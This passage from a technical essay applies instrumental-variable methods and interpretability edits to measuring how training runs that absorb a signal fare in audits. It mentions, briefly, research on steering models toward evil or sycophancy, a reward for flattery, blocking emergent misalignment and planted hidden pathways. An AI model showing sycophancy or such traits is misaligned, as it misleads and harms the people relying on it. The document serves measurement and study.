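First suppose that every run absorbed the signal. In the informative group, 60 of 100 runs did absorb it, and 6 of those failed the audit. Nobody knows how the other 40 would have done. If none of them would have failed, the overall failure rate would be 6%, and if all of them would have, it would be 46%. Now suppose that no run absorbed the signal. In the placebo group, 90 runs did not, and 49 of those failed. The other 10 are unknown, so the rate lies between 49% and 59%. In symbols, with $Y=1$ for a failure,

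$$P(Y{=}1,D{=}1\mid Z{=}1)\;\le\;E[Y(1)]\;\le\;P(Y{=}1,D{=}1\mid Z{=}1)+P(D{=}0\mid Z{=}1),$$

$$P(Y{=}1,D{=}0\mid Z{=}0)\;\le\;E[Y(0)]\;\le\;P(Y{=}1,D{=}0\mid Z{=}0)+P(D{=}1\mid Z{=}0).$$

The average effect is therefore between 6 − 59 = −53 points and 46 − 49 = −3 points. Statisticians call these limits the natural bounds. The bounds rely on random assignment and exclusion, and they hold whether or not there are defiers.

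The distance between the bounds is one minus the first stage, here 50 points. When few units comply, the bounds are too wide to be very informative. Imbens calculates them for a flu vaccination trial, reanalysed by Hirano and colleagues, in which randomly chosen physicians received letters encouraging vaccination. The letters changed whether a patient got the vaccine for only about 12% of patients, and the bounds on the vaccine's effect on flu-related hospital visits run from −24 to +64 points.

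The natural bounds treat the two groups separately. Balke and Pearl (1996), in *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data*, derived the tightest bounds that the full data allow. Gabriel, Sjölander and Sachs (2020), in *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments*, explain the method, which turns the question into a linear program, a search for the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to constraints that are also sums.

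Each run belongs to one of four compliance types. It also responds to absorption in one of four ways: it fails the audit regardless, passes regardless, fails only without absorption (absorption helps it), or fails only with absorption (absorption harms it). This makes 16 kinds of run, whose shares are unknown. Every proportion in the data is a sum of some of these shares. For example, 24% of runs in the informative group did not absorb the signal and failed. They must be never-takers or defiers, and they must be runs that fail without absorption, so

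$$0.24=q_{n,\text{fails}}+q_{n,\text{helped}}+q_{d,\text{fails}}+q_{d,\text{helped}},$$

where $q$ is the share of each kind, $n$ stands for never-takers and $d$ for defiers. The two groups supply eight such equations. The average effect is the total share harmed minus the total share helped. A computer finds the sets of shares that satisfy all eight equations and make this difference as large or as small as possible. The resulting bounds are *valid*, meaning that the true effect can't lie outside them, and *tight*, meaning that every value inside them fits the data and the assumptions. *bpbounds*, by Palmer, Ramsahai and colleagues, is a software package that calculates them.

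In the invented trial, the linear program also gives bounds of −53 to −3. It improves on the natural bounds only when the data show that there are defiers. In an extreme case, 60% of informative runs absorb the signal and all of those pass, 40% of placebo runs absorb it and all of those fail, and every run that doesn't absorb it fails. The natural bounds are then −100 to −20. Since no run can both pass and fail with absorption, the 60% must be compliers and the 40% must be defiers. Together they make up the whole population, so the effect is exactly −60.

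*Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to use features recorded before randomisation. Using them can narrow the range, but not when there are no defiers, because the width of the range is then always the share of runs that are not compliers.

### Narrowing the range

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. For the flu trial, Swanson and Hernán assume that there are no defiers, that no more than 10% of never-takers would have gone to hospital if vaccinated, and that no more than 10% of always-takers would have gone if unvaccinated. The range then shrinks from between −24 and +64 points to between −7 and +2. Lowering the limit for never-takers to 5% makes it −7 to −2. The complier estimate was about −12, so under these assumptions it overstates what vaccinating everyone would have achieved.

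Those limits are plausible because few people go to hospital with flu. An experimenter has no comparable knowledge of how often a never-taker would fail an audit if it acquired the disposition. It might be more defensible to assume that absorption doesn't raise the average failure rate of any compliance type. If there are also no defiers, the effect in the invented trial would be between −53 and −20 points, where −20, the cautious end of the range, is the intention-to-treat effect.

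Another option is to assume a limit on how much effects differ between types. If the average effects on never-takers and always-takers are each within $r$ points of the effect on compliers, the overall average differs from the effect on compliers by at most $r$ times the share of non-compliers. With $r=20$, the range is $-40\pm0.5\times20$, or −50 to −30 points. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) proves a similar result for units whose compliance depends partly on chance, an assumption that suits training runs better than fixed types do.

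Sampling error widens all of these ranges. With 100 runs in each group, a 95% interval for the average effect extends from about −62 to +9 points if the analyst uses only the natural bounds. The trial would then give good evidence that absorption helps compliers, but it would not settle whether absorption helps on average.

Reporting only the bounds on the average effect would hide the evidence about compliers. Imbens constructs two data sets in which half the units are compliers and half are never-takers. The bounds are −19 to +31 points in both, but the complier effect is −25 points in one and +25 in the other. He recommends reporting the complier effect together with the bounds, and this seems right for training trials too.

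### Data that can expose an invalid instrument

Some results are impossible if the instrument is valid. Consider the informative runs that didn't absorb the signal and failed the audit, 24% of the group. Without defiers, these are all never-takers. Under exclusion, the same share of the placebo group consists of never-takers that fail, and unabsorbed compliers that fail add to it. The placebo figure therefore can't be lower than 24%, apart from chance. The same reasoning gives four checks:

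| Runs | Informative | Placebo | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not absorbed, failed | 24% | 49% | Placebo at least as high |
| Not absorbed, passed | 16% | 41% | Placebo at least as high |
| Absorbed, failed | 6% | 1% | Informative at least as high |
| Absorbed, passed | 54% | 9% | Informative at least as high |

The invented trial passes all four, but the flu trial narrowly fails one. Of the patients whose physicians received a letter, 2.16% were unvaccinated and went to hospital, compared with 2.11% of the others. Imbens notes that the violation is too small to be statistically significant.

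Weaker checks apply when there may be defiers. The share of one group that absorbed the signal and failed, plus the share of the other group that absorbed it and passed, can't exceed 100%, because no run does both. The same limit applies to runs that did not absorb it. In the invented trial, the largest of these sums is 65%.

Passing the checks is weak evidence for the assumptions, because it shows only that some population with a valid instrument could have produced the data. Populations with an invalid instrument may fit equally well, including those in which the reward has a direct effect and the counts are the same as in the invented trial. The checks can also miss large violations. Unabsorbed compliers that fail make up 25% of the placebo group, and never-takers are 40% of runs, so the first check can detect a direct effect that raises the never-takers' failure rate only if the increase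 exceeds 25 ÷ 40, or about 63 percentage points. A failed check is still strong evidence against the assumptions.

### How many runs are enough?

With $n$ runs in each group, the standard error of the instrumental-variable ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{first stage}}\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_0^2}{n}},$$

where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of $Y-\tau_c D$ in the informative and placebo groups. This is the outcome after subtracting the estimated effect of absorption. In the invented trial the variances are about 0.15 and 0.23. With 100 runs per group, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.38/100}\div0.5$, or about 12 points. The table shows how it would change if trials of other sizes gave the same percentages.

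| Runs per group | Standard error | 95% interval for the complier effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 points | −117 to +37 |
| 25 | 25 points | −89 to +9 |
| 50 | 18 points | −74 to −6 |
| 100 | 12 points | −64 to −16 |
| 400 | 6 points | −52 to −28 |

We would learn almost nothing from ten runs per group, even though absorption prevents four-fifths of the compliers' failures. Two groups of that size would already require twice as many runs as PolyPythias provides at any one model size.

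A better outcome measure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed, because a single pass or fail carries little information about a model. Suppose auditors instead give each model many tasks and record the percentage it fails. If this percentage has a standard deviation of 15 points among runs in the same group, after subtracting the effect of absorption, and the first stage is 0.5, ten runs per group would give a standard error of about 13 points. That is nearly as precise as 100 runs per group with a single pass or fail.

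Branching also helps if a checkpoint's two branches tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.5 between the branches' values of $Y-\tau_c D$, the standard error falls from 12 points to 9. Getting the same standard error from unrelated runs would take almost twice as many runs.

### Weak instruments

An instrument that changes absorption in only a few runs is called weak. Suppose 20% of informative runs absorb the signal and 42% fail the audit, compared with 10% and 46% of placebo runs. The ratio is again −40 points (−4 ÷ 0.10). But matching the original trial's precision would take about 2,900 runs per group instead of 100, mainly because the standard error is inversely proportional to the first stage, which is the difference in absorption rates between the groups.

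The usual confidence interval also becomes unreliable. It assumes the estimated ratio follows a bell curve around the true value, which is reasonable only when the denominator is safely above zero. With 100 runs per group, this first stage of 10 points has a standard error of 5 points. If chance lowered the estimate to 5 points, the same difference in outcomes would give a ratio of −80 instead of −40. In about 2% of such trials, the estimated first stage would be zero or negative, and a negative estimate would reverse the sign of the ratio.

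A common check for a weak instrument is the F-statistic. With a single instrument, it is found by dividing the first stage by its standard error and squaring the result. *Cautions in IV* gives the usual rule of thumb that F should exceed 10. F is about 76 in the original trial and 4 in the weak one. With ten runs per group, even the original first stage of 0.50 has an F of about 8, so an instrument can be weak just because the trial is small.

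A method that Anderson and Rubin developed in the 1940s avoids dividing by the first stage. The analyst picks a candidate value for the effect, multiplies it by each run's absorption and subtracts the result from the run's outcome. If the candidate is right, the two groups should have the same average after the subtraction, apart from chance. The confidence interval contains every candidate for which the difference between these averages isn't statistically significant.

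In the original trial, a candidate of −10 points leaves a difference of $-20-(-10\times0.5)=-15$ points between the groups, with a standard error of 6.6, so the analyst rejects it. A candidate of −20 leaves −10 points, with a standard error of 6.4, so it stays in the interval. The full interval extends from −65 to −15, almost the same as the usual one. With ten runs per group, it extends from −141 to +79, wider than the usual −117 to +37. In the weak trial, it includes every possible effect on a failure rate, from −100 to +100 points. This is accurate because the weak trial can't rule out any effect size, whereas the usual interval would still seem to rule out the largest harms.

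### Adjusting the assignment during the trial

An experimenter who runs the trial in batches can use early results to decide how to divide later runs between the groups. Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, work out the best division when the experimenter can assign only an instrument. For units with recorded features $X$, the share to assign to treatment is

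$$\pi^*(X)=\frac{s_1(X)}{s_1(X)+s_0(X)},$$

where $s_1(X)$ and $s_0(X)$ are the standard deviations of the outcome after subtracting the effect of the treatment taken, as before but among units with those features. The noisier group gets more units. In one of their examples, outcomes vary more without treatment, and the control group can't get it. The rule assigns fewer units to treatment than to control when nearly everyone complies, but approaches an even split as compliance falls.

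They want the average effect in the whole population, so they also assume *unconfounded compliance*, which means that among units with the same recorded features, the effect of treatment does not depend on compliance type. The ratio for each set of features then applies to all units with those features, and averaging these ratios gives a single number instead of the range given by the natural bounds. This is a strong assumption for training runs, because an unrecorded habit of self-checking could make a model more likely to absorb a signal and also change how much absorption helps it.

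The allocation rule would save little in the invented trial. The standard deviations are 0.39 and 0.48, so the best division is 45% informative and 55% placebo, which gives the same precision as an even split with about 1% fewer runs. If one group's standard deviation were three times the other's, the saving would be 20%. The method also needs data before it can adapt. Oprescu and colleagues simulated experiments with 2,000 units and used the first 200 only to collect this initial data. A trial of 200 runs would be over by then, although a simpler version that ignored recorded features could start adapting sooner.

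Raising the first stage usually helps more. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the number of runs needed by about 30%, if the variances stay the same. Longer training might achieve this, but a fixed budget would then cover fewer runs. If doubling the training length halves the number of runs, precision improves only if the first stage rises by more than 41%, from 0.5 to above 0.71. Longer training would also bring in new compliers, so the estimate would describe a different group of runs.

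## If internal states can be changed directly, is an instrument needed?

A trial can randomise what a patient is offered, but it can't make a never-taker take the drug. Instruments are a way around that limit. The limit is weaker for a trained model, because a researcher can add, remove or swap the internal states behind a behaviour and then repeat the audit. If such an edit changed absorption and nothing else, the researcher could measure the effect of absorption in every run, including never-takers and always-takers, without dividing by a first stage.

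### Four kinds of edit

A language model processes text in layers. For each fragment of text, every layer produces a vector of activations, $h$, which later layers take as input. Three of the four edits change these vectors while the model is running.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one pass through a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three passes. In the first, the researcher records the activations as the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower pass. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activations were enough to change it.

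The activations can also come from a different model. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this version, which keeps the prompt fixed and varies the model, from ordinary patching, which keeps the model fixed and varies the prompt. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's activations between a base model and its preference-tuned version, then measures how much the preference for the favoured response changes. An experimenter could move states between two branches of a checkpoint in the same way.

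*Steering* pushes a model along a trait's direction, $v$, such as the difference between its average activations over responses that show the trait and over responses that show the opposite. As the model writes, its activations at one layer become

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. A coefficient of $c=0.5$ therefore pushes the model by half that length.

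*Removing a direction* deletes the part of the activations that lies along it. The edit is $h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one. For example, removing the direction $(1,0)$ from the activations $(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$.

*Scaling a fine-tuning update* changes the parameters instead. If $\theta_0$ are the parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ those after it, the edited model uses $\theta_0+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$. Setting $\alpha=0$ restores the starting model and $\alpha=1$ keeps the trained one. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies this to models that control robots, to trade a trained style of movement against success on tasks outside the fine-tuning. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors that approximate scaled updates. But scaling shrinks everything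 that fine-tuning changed, so it can't separate the lesson from the side effects.

### The two-by-two experiment

Patching is an application of causal mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of a cause into an indirect effect, through some intermediate variable, and a direct effect, through everything else. Let $Y(z,d)$ again be a run's outcome under assignment $z$ and absorption $d$. Then

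$$\text{total}=Y(1,D(1))-Y(0,D(0)),$$
$$\text{direct}=Y(1,0)-Y(0,0),$$
$$\text{indirect}=Y(0,D(1))-Y(0,D(0)).$$

The average total effect is the intention-to-treat effect. The direct effect compares the two kinds of training with the absorbed state absent from both. For the indirect effect, each model keeps placebo training but has the absorption it would have had under the informative reward.

To measure these, an experimenter would apply each of two edits to the finished models from both kinds of training. One edit removes the absorbed state wherever it occurs, and the other adds it wherever it is missing. Auditors would test every model under both edits, and the experimenter would repeat the absorption test to confirm that the edits had worked. The table continues the invented trial of 200 runs, with the original audit results in the middle column.

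| Failure rate | State removed | No edit | State present in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo training | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| Informative reward | 50% | 30% | 22% |

With the state removed, the runs with the informative reward still fail 5 points less often, so the direct effect is −5 points. Subtracting this from the total effect of −20 leaves an indirect effect of −15. Assignment changed absorption in half the runs, so the effect among compliers is −15 ÷ 0.5 = −30 points, not the −40 from the ordinary ratio.

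Comparing the last column with the first shows that absorption lowers the failure rate by an average of 28 points across all runs, whichever training they had. The original trial couldn't provide this average, which could combine effects of −30 points among compliers, −20 among never-takers and −50 among always-takers. With perfect edits, a developer could learn the average effect without an instrument or even a randomised reward, because each model would serve as its own control.

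### When the direct effect depends on the state

The subtraction assumes that the direct effect is the same whether or not the state is present. In the table, it is −5 points in both edited columns. If it were −15 with the state present, the bottom right entry would be 12% instead of 22%. Absorption would then lower failures by 28 points after placebo training and 38 after the informative reward, so a single number could not describe its effect.

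Real models can behave like this. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran a similar two-by-two comparison on pairs of models, each pair made up of a base model and a further-trained version of it. Zhou split both models at the same layer and combined each model's early state with each model's late layers. The early state corresponds roughly to the absorbed state, and the late layers to the other changes that training made. The outcome was the difference in logits between the trained model's choice of next token and the base model's, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token.

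In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base model's late layers with the trained ones moved this gap by an average of 0.76 logits when the early state came from the base model and 2.44 logits when it came from the trained model. Measuring the late layers' effect only with the base model's early state would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of their effect in the trained model.

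The size of this interaction varied widely, from −0.54 to +2.20 logits across seven models derived from Llama-3.1-8B. It was close to zero for the mathematics model OpenMath2 on mathematics prompts, where the trained late layers moved the gap by 3.43 logits after the base model's state and 3.28 after their own. Teaching the same behaviour in a different way can also change the interaction. Zhou fine-tuned models to give identical responses, which users requested either in ordinary language or with invented codes. The codes produced the larger interaction in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. A trial of absorption would therefore need all four edited cells, since an interaction can't be calculated from only the two with the state removed.

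### Removing too little or too much

Editing the absorbed state directly depends on knowing where it is, and a plausible guess can be wrong. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Copying the coordinates that seemed likely to carry the improvement raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. In their tests, 16 such directions were enough to reach 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

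But the two models also differ in the side effects of training, so editing the directions along which they differ may transfer or remove those side effects along with the lesson. Either mistake would change the result of the invented trial.

| What the edit removes | Failure, informative | Failure, placebo | Apparent direct effect | Estimate for compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The absorbed state alone | 50% | 55% | −5 points | −30 points |
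| Half of the state's effect | 40% | 52.5% | −12.5 points | −15 points |
| The state and the reward's side effects | 55% | 55% | 0 | −40 points |

An incomplete edit leaves some absorption in place, and the calculation counts it as a direct effect. An edit that removes too much hides the direct effect and brings back the original error.

Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression*, analyse the first mistake for instruments in general. Analysts often compress a complicated treatment, such as a patient's whole course of care, into a short summary. If the summary omits something that the instrument changes and that affects the outcome, exclusion fails. They therefore build the summary from the directions in which the instrument moves the treatment. In a simulation, this method identified changes that improved the outcome,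 whereas a standard summary led to changes that made it worse.

The remedy would not separate absorption from side effects in a training trial. With only two kinds of training to compare, the linear version of the method finds a single direction, the average difference between the two groups of runs. That difference also includes any side effects of the informative reward.

### When part of a state has a larger effect than the whole

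Researchers can look for a narrower direction by training one to produce the behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until copying only the activations along it changes the model's answer as intended. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested whether the effects of such directions come from the model or from the search. They compared them with the effects of copying the whole activation vector at the same place, which requires no training and transfers everything the model computed there.

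In six small models, copying along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. This is possible because the rest of the vector can change the output in the opposite direction. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activation vectors and $w$ the direction in which the output is most sensitive. To a first approximation, copying the whole vector changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, and copying along a direction $d$ of length one changes it by $(d\cdot w)(d\cdot\Delta)$.

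For example, let $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$. Copying the whole vector changes the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21, and copying only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. A search for the direction with the largest effect will therefore return the halfway direction, even though the two inputs differ only along the first axis.

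Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested the last vector before the output, in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Copying that whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. The learned directions had median effects of 1.64 to 3.00 times that total effect, depending on the model. When they searched for directions that matched it, instead of ones that produced the intended answer as strongly as possible, the median error was only 3.0%. Inside the six small models, they also found 4,300 places where copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect but the learned direction did, though usually a small one.

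Adding a learned direction to placebo-trained runs could therefore exaggerate the effect of absorption, perhaps two- or threefold. Directions computed as a plain difference of averages are safer, since over most of the tasks they had 0.88 times the combined effect of copying whole vectors. These results cover copying within base models, and Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that the numbers don't carry over to steering or removal. They also raise the possibility, which nobody has yet tested in this way, that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour might do so by a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the usual route intact.

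Edits can also put a network into states that no input would produce. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that answers "true" when two internal values add up to more than 1, which without edits happens only when both of its inputs are true. The values are 0.50 and 0.55 when both inputs are true, and 0.45 and 0.05 when only the first is. Replacing the 0.50 with the 0.45 should change nothing, because the first input is true in both cases. But 0.45 and 0.55 add up to exactly 1, so the network answers "false".

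In larger networks, such states can activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour after an edit. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained models, where they stayed inactive on every test prompt. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful edits with learned directions worked mainly through the planted pathways. The models gave the expected answers, so the success rate alone would not have revealed that the edits relied on these pathways.

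### Directions that exist before the reward

Steering can succeed even when the training under study did not create the direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Others have proposed this kind of direction as a measure of absorption. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early directions still steered the finished model after its later training on demonstrations, preferences and rewards. Most of this held for a second model, Apertus-8B, but directions for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished model.

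If adding a sycophancy direction to a placebo-trained run makes it sycophantic, that shows the direction can cause sycophancy, but not that a reward for flattery works by strengthening it. There may also be more than one such direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three steered the model, but their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Removing one might leave the others largely in place.

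A model's training also affects how it responds to steering. Steering OLMo-3 towards evil or sycophancy had less effect after the DPO stage than before it. This is another reason to expect interactions in the two-by-two experiment.

### Sham edits

Edits to a model's activations need a control, because any large disturbance to them can change the model's behaviour. The control should be similar to sham surgery, in which patients have an incision but not the procedure itself.

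| Sham edit | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Copying a model's own activations back into it | Faults in the editing software |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | Effects of any disturbance of that size |
| Adding a direction built from shuffled trait labels | Effects of the example texts, whatever trait they show |

Zhou used the first of these and recovered the model's original scores exactly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the other two, with three seeds for each, and found that the real directions had effects three to ten times as large as those of the shams. For sycophancy, the shams lowered the trait score in eight of ten comparisons, so a real edit should be compared with the sham result, not with the unedited model.

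A randomised placebo group provides some of the same protection. Suppose that removing any direction damages the models in the invented trial and raises every failure rate by 6 points. With the state removed, the rates become 56% in the informative group and 61% in the placebo group. The damage is the same in both groups and cancels, so the direct effect is still −5 points and the estimate for compliers is still −30. But an experimenter who compared the informative runs only with their own edited versions would see failures rise from 30% to 56%. Dividing that 26-point rise by the 60% of runs that had absorbed the signal would give an effect of 43 points, but the true effect for those runs is 33.

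### A randomised edit is also an instrument

Researchers can also edit a model during training to stop a state from forming. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, did this to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 97. Before it generalised, its internal representations became concentrated in fewer directions, which they measured as a fall in spectral entropy.

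To test whether generalisation depends on this concentration, they hindered the concentration by replacing 10% of each example's representation with another example's at every training step. Generalisation normally came after 14,360 steps, and this mixing delayed it by an average of 5,020 steps ($p=0.044$).

Mixing might also have changed the overall size of the parameters, another suspected cause of the delay. In a norm-matched control, the researchers continued the mixing but rescaled the parameters to follow their usual growth. The average delay rose to 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 runs generalised within the time allowed, so a change in parameter size doesn't seem to explain the delay. But Truong and colleagues could not exclude other side effects of mixing, on the gradients, the optimiser's running averages or the attention mechanism. They call their evidence "interventional" rather than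 causal, and think a full test would have to randomise the entropy while controlling everything else that changes during training. A sham that disturbed the representations equally but let them concentrate would come closer to such a test.

In trial terms, mixing is an instrument for concentration, and any side effects would violate the exclusion restriction. An experimenter could use the same design to study absorption. Every run would receive the informative reward. A random half would also get an edit that blocks absorption throughout training, as Nadaf blocked the directions behind emergent misalignment, and the other half would get a sham edit.

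| Edit during training | Absorbed the signal | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | 60% | 30% |
| Blocking | 10% | 48% |

The first stage is 50 points and the difference in failures is −18 points, so the ratio is −18 ÷ 0.5 = −36 points. The compliers are now the runs that absorb the signal unless the edit blocks it. Both groups received the informative reward, so its side effects cancel if the edit does not change them. The estimate still requires an exclusion restriction for the edit, that blocking affects the audit only by preventing absorption. If blocking also adds 3 points to the failure rate by making the models worse at programming, the true effect is −15 ÷ 0.5 = −30 points.

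The estimates of −36 from the edit and −40 from the reward are both too large, though their closeness could be falsely reassuring. A helpful side effect of the reward and a harmful side effect of blocking both exaggerate the benefit of absorption. Harm from an edit that adds the state makes the benefit look smaller. If such an edit raised absorption in placebo runs by 50 points and did the same 3 points of damage, failures would fall by only 12 points and the ratio would be −24. An experimenter who suspects that all edits do some harm could therefore use one edit that blocks absorption and one that adds it. The true effect should lie between the two estimates, provided that absorption has a similar effect on the runs that each edit changes.
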